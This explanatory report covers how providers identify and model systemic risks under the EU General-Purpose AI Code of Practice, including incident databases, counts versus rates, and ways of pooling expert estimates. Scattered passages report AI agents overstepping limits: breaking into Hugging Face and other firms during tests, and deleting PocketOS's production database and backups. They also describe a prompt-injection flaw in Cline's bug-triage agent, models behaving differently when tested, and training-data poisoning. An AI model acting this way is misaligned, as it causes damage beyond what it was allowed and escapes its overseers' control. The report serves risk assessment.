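# Systemic risk identification and scenario modelling under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

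## What the Code requires and the terms it uses

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks and be built into other firms' products. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. Its Safety and Security Chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Alexander Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an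 unofficial site by one of that chapter's vice-chairs, reproduces the full text.

A provider that signs the chapter commits to identifying the large-scale harms its model could cause, judging how likely and how severe they are, and holding the model back if the risk is unacceptable. Much of this work does not involve the model directly. Staff collect evidence from outside the company, decide which risks are systemic, write scenarios of how each could happen, and trace the path from the model's abilities to the harm. This report covers that early part of the assessment.

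### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the firms that build on the model and the people who use what they build.

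The condition about capabilities narrows the definition of systemic risk the most. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do, so the threshold rises whenever a stronger model comes out. On a strict reading, the definition of systemic risk excludes any harm that ordinary models can cause equally well, however severe it is.

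Under Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reprints from the consolidated text of July 2026, a provider is covered if its model has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates the model as equivalent. A model trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) is presumed to have such capabilities, and its provider must then notify the Commission. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers factors such as the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, as the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explain.

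The compute threshold is a proxy for capability, and a provider can contest it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the provider must show, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces beside the Code, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest.

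Once a model is in the class, Article 55(1) imposes four duties on its provider:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level
- track and report serious incidents
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the one relevant to risk identification. It covers the sources of those risks, and risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. The Act states this duty in one sentence and gives no method for meeting it, and the Code exists largely to provide one.

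The legal benefit of signing the Code is less settled than many summaries suggest. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical norm from the European standards bodies) is published. The phrase "presumption of conformity" appears only in the next sentence, where it concerns harmonised standards. Such a presumption means that the regulator starts out assuming the provider has met its duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) go further than the Article's wording and describe compliance with the Code as giving this presumption. The Code's own statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

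Different phrases in consecutive sentences probably mean different things, so it is safer for a provider to assume that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can still find fault with a signatory that has followed the Code. Lawyers may continue to disagree about this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) reports that Christoph Winter, general editor of the commentary on these articles, said when it appeared in April 2026 that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

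The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Article 55* in the Future of Life Institute's annotated edition of the Act. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover new models first and extend to models that were already on the market in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Between August 2025 and August 2026, the EU amended the Act. The amendment, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers finished applications. The four duties of Article 55(1) remain in the amended text.

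### Who has signed, and what the others owe

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the Commission updates, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

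A firm can sign the Code without having a model with systemic risk. If the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 providers of such models is roughly right, and some of those providers have not signed, then many signatories do not yet have a model to which the chapter applies.

A provider that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta or DeepSeek would owe every duty in Article 55(1) for any model in the systemic risk class on the EU market. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright. A non-signatory can design its own way of identifying and modelling risks, but it has to persuade officials who routinely read assessments based on the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested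 when the Code came out that the Safety and Security chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might shape norms well beyond Europe. The AI Office will very likely also use the chapter as a benchmark for non-signatories in the EU.

### The four steps, and the trouble with their order

Measure 1.2 of the chapter describes a full assessment as a loop:

1. Identify the systemic risks stemming from the model (Commitment 2).
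2. Analyse each of them (Commitment 3).
3. Determine whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the provider has written into its Framework, the standing document on how it manages systemic risk (Measure 4.1).
4. If they are not acceptable, add safety or security mitigations and begin again at identification (Measure 4.2).

A signatory must complete the full risk assessment at least once before placing a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to think its case that the risks are acceptable no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or after giving the model new tools. It must also reassess its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter checks at trigger points it chooses, such as a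 given amount of training compute. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

Identification consists of deciding which risks are systemic (Measure 2.1) and writing scenarios (Measure 2.2). Analysis has five elements: gathering model-independent information (3.1), testing the model (3.2), modelling the risk (3.3), estimating its probability and severity (3.4) and monitoring the model after release (3.5). The early work is Measures 2.1, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.3.

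The numbering of the measures does not reliably show the order in which a signatory can carry them out. Measure 3.1 is part of risk analysis, where a signatory gathers model-independent information about a risk it has already identified. But Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to take such information into account when it first lists candidate risks, and refers to Measure 3.1 for it. Read literally, this is circular, because the signatory needs the information to identify risks but must identify the risks before it knows what information to gather.

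Commitment 3 partly resolves the ordering problem, because its five elements "may overlap and may need to be implemented recursively". On its face, this wording covers only the elements of analysis. But Measure 2.1's cross-reference to Measure 3.1 would make no sense unless a provider could start on Measure 3.1 early, so the workable reading is that providers gather evidence at least twice.

Suppose a provider searches an incident database and finds that fraud gangs have used a rival's model to talk to thousands of bank customers at once. The provider adds large-scale fraud to its list of candidate risks. If fraud remains on the list after screening, the provider writes scenarios for it, then gathers narrower evidence, such as how much of the gangs' labour the model replaced and how the banks noticed the fraud. It models the risk using both rounds of evidence. If the modelling reveals a route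 to harm that no scenario covered, the provider revises the scenarios.

Every signatory must treat four risks as identified, whatever its own evidence shows: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A provider that skips the broad search must still analyse these four, but it can miss risks that nobody listed in advance.

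Scenarios also affect testing. Appendix 3.2 requires testers drawing out a model's abilities to at least match the skill of the misusers relevant to the scenario, so if the scenario describes the attacker vaguely, it is unclear how much skill the testers need. Measure 3.3 then requires the modelling to take the test results into account.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

The Code uses "systemic risk source" for any factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with others. Appendix 1.3 lists dozens of them, under headings that distinguish model capabilities, propensities and affordances.

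A capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing a program that exploits it. Offensive cyber capabilities come first on the Code's list. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as habitually using administrators' passwords without permission when it comes across them during routine maintenance. The Code lists this kind of conduct as "lawlessness", meaning disregard for the law or for other people's legally protected interests. An affordance is something the model's configuration and setting let it do. The same model has affordances when running as a thousand parallel copies with a live internet connection that it lacks on an isolated test machine.

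The distinction between capabilities, propensities and affordances is useful in practice. To measure a capability, testers try to elicit the model's best performance. To measure a propensity, they observe what the model tends to do without that pressure, which is harder because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Affordances are partly the provider's choice, so it can lower the risk without changing the model, for example by cutting its internet connection. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, which contains the Act's explanation of systemic risk, includes the same mix of factors. Systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and they depend on conditions of misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools.

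The Code's list of affordances also includes facts about the outside world, such as the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders, but does not distinguish them from the affordances themselves. "Contextual factor" is a better name for each of these facts.

"Model" also has a special meaning in the Safety and Security Chapter, where it generally refers to all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards. It is therefore not enough for a provider to assess only the product it sells, with its refusals in place.

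Zacherl's copy of the glossary defines "risk modelling" as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. Developers usually call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided that name because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

### Three standards of quality

The Code sets a level of quality for each measure, using three terms defined in its glossary. "Best practice" is what the providers of these models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Because there are so few of these providers, the benchmark is the consensus of a small industry. "State of the art" is a higher standard, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose. Depending on the risk, a provider may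 meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

"Appropriate" is often a stricter standard in this chapter than the word suggests in ordinary English. In a recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

| Measure | What the signatory does | Standard in the text |
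|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Decides which risks are systemic | A structured process; no level named |
| 2.2 | Writes scenarios for each identified risk | Appropriate, including in number and level of detail |
| 3.1 | Gathers model-independent information | Breadth and depth appropriate for the risk |
| 3.3 | Models the pathways to harm | At least state of the art |

The strictest wording thus applies to the last of the four activities, which has to build on the other three. A provider could meet Measure 3.3's requirement on method by applying the most advanced modelling in the field to a few undetailed scenarios, but the result would be no better than the scenarios. Measure 2.2 is the only real guard against this, and it sets the standard for scenarios with a single adjective, so a provider could argue that five, or even two, were enough.

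The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a modelling method that every provider adopts becomes best practice and is no longer state of the art. The drafters are unlikely to have meant that a method stops being good enough because everyone uses it, and the recitals call for reading the text in light of its purpose. Still, a provider cannot meet the standard just by copying its competitors. It has to follow the research, and under Measure 10.1 it must be able to show the AI Office, on request, why it chose a given practice.

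The recital on proportionality ties the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail of documentation and reporting, to the size of the systemic risk at each point in the model's life. This is sensible but slightly circular, since the assessment is supposed to determine the size of the risk. A provider therefore has to start with a rough judgement and correct it as the assessment proceeds.

The recital on precaution covers cases where the evidence is too thin for a complete assessment. In it, Signatories recognise that risk identification should take account of where current adoption rates and research trends are heading. If a model has few users today but that number doubles every few months, its provider should therefore identify risks with the expected later number of users in mind. The fact that no incident database contains a case of a risk yet is not enough reason to leave it off the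 list.

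## Gathering evidence from literature, incidents and the market

Model-independent information is evidence that can inform the assessment of several models, such as a study of how phishing gangs work. Measure 3.1, as Zacherl reproduces it, lists eight ways to gather such information. Five use documents and data: web searches, literature reviews, market analysis, reviews of training data, and reviews of incident data. The other three are forecasts, expert panels and surveys of the public.

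The list opens with "such as" and ends with "and/or", so the methods are examples. A signatory can meet the measure by gathering the relevant information with some of them or in another way. In practice, it will almost always need incident data, because other measures call for them. Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to take serious incidents and near misses into account when it lists candidate risks. Measure 9.1 commits it to reviewing outside sources such as police reports, media reports and incident databases.

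Two of the methods, reviewing training data and studying what rivals' models can do, fit the definition of model-independent information awkwardly, since each concerns particular models. They are best read as model-independent because one dataset is often used to train several models, and knowledge of a rival's product is relevant to everything the provider releases.

### Web searches and literature reviews

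A web search takes little effort and gives the most recent evidence. The Code mentions open-source intelligence, which means systematically collecting and analysing material that anyone can access, such as forum posts, code repositories and security firms' reports. This works well for cyber offence, fraud and influence campaigns, because victims and researchers often publish what they find. It is less useful for CBRN risks, because people who know how to make these weapons have good reasons to keep that knowledge private.

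A web search can turn up a new attack technique well before an incident database does, as happened with Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline's developers had set an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and anyone could make the agent run commands by writing instructions in a report's title. A security researcher published the flaw on 9 February 2026, after trying for more than five weeks to get the company to respond. Eight days later an attacker used a stolen credential to release a tampered version of one of Cline's tools. In September the case was among the newest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, so a provider relying on the database alone would have learned of the technique about seven months late.

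Web searches mislead mainly through repetition, since twenty articles may all rest on one press release. Some of the material is also wrong. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists, among the database's new entries for May to July, a KPMG report that allegedly contained invented citations and inaccurate case studies of AI agents, and a security firm's AI-assisted threat report that allegedly got another company's web domains blocked. An analyst therefore has to trace each claim to whoever first observed the event and count all the articles that repeat it as one source.

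A literature review takes longer, perhaps several weeks of a specialist's time, but it provides details that a risk model needs and news reports seldom contain, such as how an attack works step by step, how often people fail at it and how well experts do without AI. It is probably the best documentary method for CBRN and manipulation, because research on weapons programmes and on persuasion goes back decades.

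The literature ages quickly. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's published figures to estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers about 60% of the time in difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025, and about 8% of the time in the last three months of that year. A paper based on tests from that July would have overstated the problem more than sevenfold by the end of the year. Older studies of dangerous capabilities usually understate the risk instead, because the developer may have since twice replaced a model that failed to help with some task.

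### Rivals' models and training data

In the Code, market analysis mainly means studying what other models can do. A provider needs this to apply the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to frontier capabilities. It also shows what help attackers can already get elsewhere, and so how much a new model would add. Commitment 6 includes a similar comparison, under which a signatory need not secure a model against theft if a more capable model is publicly available for download.

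Reading rivals' published test results takes little effort, but the scores are often not comparable because developers run the same benchmark with different tools and settings. Testing the rivals' models directly takes more effort but provides better evidence. Both forms of market analysis are best suited to misuse risks because they help assess what an attacker would gain.

A provider that measures uplift only against rival models can underestimate risk. If a rival's model already explains how to do something dangerous, the provider may conclude that its own release adds almost nothing. If every provider reasons this way, each release looks harmless while the help available to attackers keeps growing. It is safer to measure uplift twice, once against the best rival model and once against no AI.

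Only the provider can review its training data. This probably takes the most work of the five methods, because the training set of an advanced model is far too large for people to read. Staff have to sample it, search it for particular phrases or run automated classifiers over it. The Code's example is a search for data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. A review might also find virology protocols that nobody meant to include, or questions from a test the provider plans to use, which would inflate the model's score on that test.

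These uses make it most relevant to CBRN and loss of control. However, a clean result is weak evidence, because a sample will probably miss a few hundred planted documents among billions, and a model may infer from harmless texts what a filter has removed.

### The two main incident databases

Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database (AIID) as crowd-sourced. People submit media reports, and editors group them under numbered incidents. Atherton counted 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, up from 108 from November 2025 to January 2026.

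The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It gathers news articles automatically, and an AI system writes the summaries and labels. The monitor held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, some 630 more than around 10 November. That increase over roughly three weeks was larger than the AIID's growth in the nine months to July.

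| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | People submit reports and editors review them | Software collects news articles |
| What counts | Harms and near-harms | Incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1681 (September 2026) | About 19,565 entries (December 2026) |
| Typical problem | Uneven coverage, long delays | Duplicates and general warnings |

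Most entries in either collection have little to do with systemic risk. The AIID's newest incidents in September included unpermitted gas turbines at an xAI data centre and a duck killed by a self-driving car. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voice or images account for about half of all reported incidents. Atherton sorted the 148 new AIID incidents into ten groups, the largest of which was scams and impersonation, with 27. Eleven incidents concerned AI agents and cybersecurity, and none of the ten groups was about CBRN. A provider can therefore expect some useful cases on cyber offence and manipulation, but should not draw conclusions about biological weapons risk from the lack of a CBRN group.

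Labels need checking too. The OECD monitor's hazards for 1 and 2 December 2026 included a general warning from Elon Musk about human extinction, a forecast of collapsing asset prices, and an AI-driven attack on two Greek ministries that defenders stopped. Only the attack is an event a provider could learn from. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out that human reviewers also classify incidents and harms differently depending on their background, and recommends regular audits of the databases.

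Both collections depend on journalists. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press prefers surprising or controversial cases. Only a very small fraction of the cases the press covers reach the AIID, and almost all of those come from English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors and reports that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. A count of incidents by developer therefore partly measures how well known each developer is.

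Slow harms are largely missing from incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. This gap is serious for harmful manipulation because the Code's description of that risk stresses influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Of the 25 incidents that Atherton grouped under political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, because reports of fake election videos there prompted Atherton to search the local press for older cases. Atherton explains this and warns against treating the groups as measures of frequency. A provider that counted the entries without reading the explanation might overestimate how much of the world's AI propaganda concerns Kosovo.

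Trends over time are even harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each mishap less newsworthy. It argues that under-reporting probably dominates by a wide margin. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that past totals also keep changing as editors add old cases. The database publishes data views showing reporting lag and which outlets supply its reports, so an analyst can at least check how far these problems affect a given set of cases.

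### Counts and rates

In an invented example, a provider finds 40 reports of AI agents deleting customers' data in a year when agents carried out 1 billion tasks. The next year it finds 120 reports, and agents carried out 6 billion tasks. Reports per billion tasks have fallen from 40 to 20, even though the total number of reports has tripled.

Either figure could mislead the provider if used alone. It would conclude from the count that agents were becoming more dangerous, while it might conclude from the rate that the problem was going away. Suppose journalists covered one deletion in ten in the first year but only one in twenty in the second, because they had lost interest in the story. The true number of deletions would then have risen sixfold, from 400 to 2,400, while the rate stayed the same.

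Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw incident count combines: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems (exposure), and how often use leads to harm. They applied this method to conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. Using OpenAI's figures, user numbers and market shares, they estimated that such conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of about 1.7. Over the same period, all conversations in which users sought support about self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harm fell by almost half.

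That estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a probability of about 59% that exposure rose while the rate of harm fell, and about 10% that the problem was escalating. Their method was inconclusive in the remaining cases.

The incident databases gave much lower numbers. The AIID had 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had 8 and 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. Anyone using the monitor to count incidents has to do this cleaning first.

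The method also fails for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For cyber offence, a provider can use incident data to learn that an attack happened and how it worked, but will have to get success rates from tests or experts.

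### Near misses, and incidents that nobody has to report

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Those industries value near misses because people can learn the same lesson from a failure whether or not someone was hurt, and the paper counts near misses as incidents for the same reason. Under Measures 1.3 and 7.6, a near miss involving a provider's own model or a similar one can be grounds for the provider to reassess its Framework or update its Model Report.

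Commitment 9, however, requires reports only of serious incidents. Near misses enter those reports as supporting data, when the provider has noticed a pattern that is probably connected to the incident. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
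- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved and must analyse the root cause. These reports would be far better evidence than news stories, but they go to the AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no rule requires the EU to pool or publish them.

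Other providers learn from an incident report only if the AI Office passes on information from it or the developer shares it privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

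Some incidents may never be reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether the company had to, since the break-in arguably caused none of those harms. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports wider doubts among legal experts about how far the EU's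 powers reach when models escape from tests.

The Code does not settle whether a serious cybersecurity breach is a serious incident. Its five-day deadline presupposes that it is, but the Code's glossary says that the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that the Act's narrower definition governs. The AI Office seems unlikely to accept that argument. According to Fischer and Presta, it judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

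GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and ensuring that the lessons reach the whole industry. Without such changes, the public record will probably lack many of the events most relevant to loss of control, which tend to happen inside developers' own tests. Events that are made public can also be disclosed late. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test run, and did so only when a newspaper asked. A provider has to repeat its searches to catch late disclosures, and should check its own test logs for similar events.

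### Following a finding through the assessment

A finding matters only if it changes something later in the assessment. Consider OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. A provider could carry this finding through the process as follows:

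1. Staff save the entry and look for PocketOS's own account of what happened, because an AI system wrote the monitor's summary.
2. They work out the candidate risk. One company's lost database is not systemic, but the same failure at many companies using the same model might be, especially if some are hospitals or banks.
3. They write a scenario. A model update makes agents slightly more inclined to delete things when confused, and thousands of companies receive it on the same day.
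4. They set a parameter. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so the risk model gives human supervision almost no credit as a barrier once an agent has permission to delete backups.
5. They design a test. Evaluators give the model an ambiguous task and a working delete command in a copy of a company's system, and count how often the model uses the command.

The fifth step follows from Measure 3.2, which requires model-independent information to inform the design of evaluations. The PocketOS case cannot show how often such incidents happen. To estimate that, the provider would need to know how many agents run with such permissions. If nobody knows, the risk model should use a wide range of values. Staff should also record the findings they reject and why, so that they can reconsider them if a similar case appears.

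### Signs of a search done for show

Since no single method is compulsory, the provider's records of its process and key decisions are more useful for judging a search than a checklist of methods. The AI Office can request these records under Measure 10.1. They ought to include the search dates, queries, databases, exclusion criteria, and what staff did with each finding, so that an outsider can tell whether the provider searched and found nothing or did not search at all.

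A reference list made up of the developer's own papers is another bad sign. Some of those papers belong there, because a developer knows things about its models that nobody else does. But its researchers are likely to share its assumptions about which risks are realistic, and they rarely have direct contact with the victims of an attack or the police who investigated it.

The most telling sign that a provider did not search properly is that none of its conclusions changed. A proper search can leave everything as it was if it covers one well-studied risk that the provider reviewed three months earlier. But a proper search on all four specified risks in 2026, when AI agents broke out of several developers' tests and into other companies' systems, would very likely have given the provider a reason to add a risk, rewrite a scenario, adjust a parameter or run a new test.

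## Using experts, forecasts and affected people as evidence

Documents and data mostly describe what has already happened. For a harm with no precedent, such as an epidemic caused with an AI model's help, a provider has to rely partly on people's judgement. The three remaining methods in Measure 3.1 gather it from experts, forecasters and the public.

Interviews are the easiest way to start collecting expert evidence. A grid engineer can explain in an hour how operators restart a network after an attack and what might slow them down. Interviews are good for learning how something works but poor for estimating probabilities, because one person's estimate may be far off and the provider cannot tell. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes this weakness in natural resource management, where expert estimates often come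 from informal and largely untested procedures despite evidence that structured ones work better.

### Running an expert panel

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) already has a manual for structured expert panels, *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014), which covers three methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see one another's answers without names, and answer again. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator helps the group agree on a single judgement. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) reports that EFSA's courses teach all three along with a semi-formal method.

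The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi with a discussion between the two rounds. It is not specific to biology or medicine, although *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues in bioengineering, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains it to people who run trials for rare diseases.

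Suppose a provider wants to estimate how likely hackers using AI are to cause a major blackout. It begins by choosing people with different knowledge: a grid engineer, someone who responds to cyberattacks, a researcher who follows state-backed hackers, an AI evaluator, and a generalist with a good forecasting record. Some should have no ties to the provider. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* treats a diverse group as best practice because its members bring different perspectives and question each other's reasoning.

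The provider then needs a question whose answer can be checked later. "Could AI cause blackouts?" is too vague. A better version is "During 2027, will a cyberattack by people using a general-purpose AI model cut off electricity to at least one million people in the EU for 24 hours or more, according to a national cybersecurity agency?" Even specialists get wording wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to readers' comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had to revise its report because of an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict. A panellist's prediction of what the panel will conclude is different from their own estimate of how likely the event is.

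Each expert writes down a first estimate, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's, because people tend to move their estimates toward those of the first or most senior speaker. The facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses them. In the bioengineering exercise, participants tried to agree on what terms meant but not on the scores. The scores stayed anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. In the blackout example, the group might discover that one expert had counted outages of only a few hours. After the discussion, everyone gives a second estimate, again in private.

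To check calibration, the provider asks each expert questions whose answers it already knows, such as how long certain past outages lasted. If an expert gives ten ranges and is 90% confident in each, about nine should contain the true answer. If only five do, the expert is overconfident, and the provider should be suspicious of that person's narrow ranges.

Calibration checks are much less helpful for judging who is right about catastrophes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. By the time FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and how worried they were about long-term risks were all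 close to zero.

### Pooling five estimates

After the second round, the five experts in the blackout example put the probability at 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The provider could combine these estimates in at least three ways:

- The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by five.
- The median is the middle estimate.
- The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the fifth root.

| Method | Pooled estimate | If the 10% were 20% | If the 0.1% were 0.001% |
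|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.66% | 4.66% | 2.64% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.83% | 0.96% | 0.33% |

The arithmetic mean is more than three times the geometric mean. If the provider had decided in advance to accept a probability of at most 1.5%, its choice of formula would determine whether the risk was acceptable. It should therefore choose the formula before it sees the estimates.

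The arithmetic mean is defensible when one expert may be right and the provider does not know which. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case and adds that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. A provider that wants the expected harm, meaning the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, should usually use the arithmetic mean. If the event would cut off a million people, the expected number cut off per year is 26,600 under the arithmetic mean and about 8,300 under the geometric mean. The drawback is that the expert who said 10% accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic result, which is nearly worthless if that person misread the question.

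Random error also distorts the arithmetic mean. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that an estimate of a probability near zero can be only slightly too low but far too high, so careless answers push the average towards 50%. The median does not have this problem, which makes it a good choice for a large panel with a few careless members. However, it is unaffected by how worried the most worried expert is. In the example, that expert could have said 90% and the median would still be 1%.

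The geometric mean suits cases where the experts are about equally reliable, their estimates differ by factors of ten or more, and the very low ones rest on real knowledge. However, a single overconfident low estimate can pull it down too far. If one of the five blackout estimates drops from 0.1% to 0.001%, the pooled estimate falls by 60%, and if one is zero, the pooled estimate is zero. The pooled probabilities of an event happening and not happening may also not add up to 100%. *Aggregating forecasts* illustrates this with two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The geometric mean is 89.0% for rain and about 4.5% for no rain. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead (4 to 1 and 99 to 1) gives 95.2% and 4.8%. For the five blackout estimates, this method gives 0.85%, which differs little from the geometric mean of the probabilities.

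Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that the median forecast and the geometric mean of the odds (equivalent to averaging log odds) have been more accurate than the arithmetic mean of probabilities on yes/no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. This is good evidence for ordinary questions but weaker evidence for catastrophes that may happen once in a century, because almost none of those forecasts are ever tested.

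Assessors cannot tell from the numbers alone which formula is right. One commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which is absurdly high. Another commenter gives the same ten numbers for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the sequence's length, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. In this case the tenth person is right, and the other nine estimates should have almost no weight.

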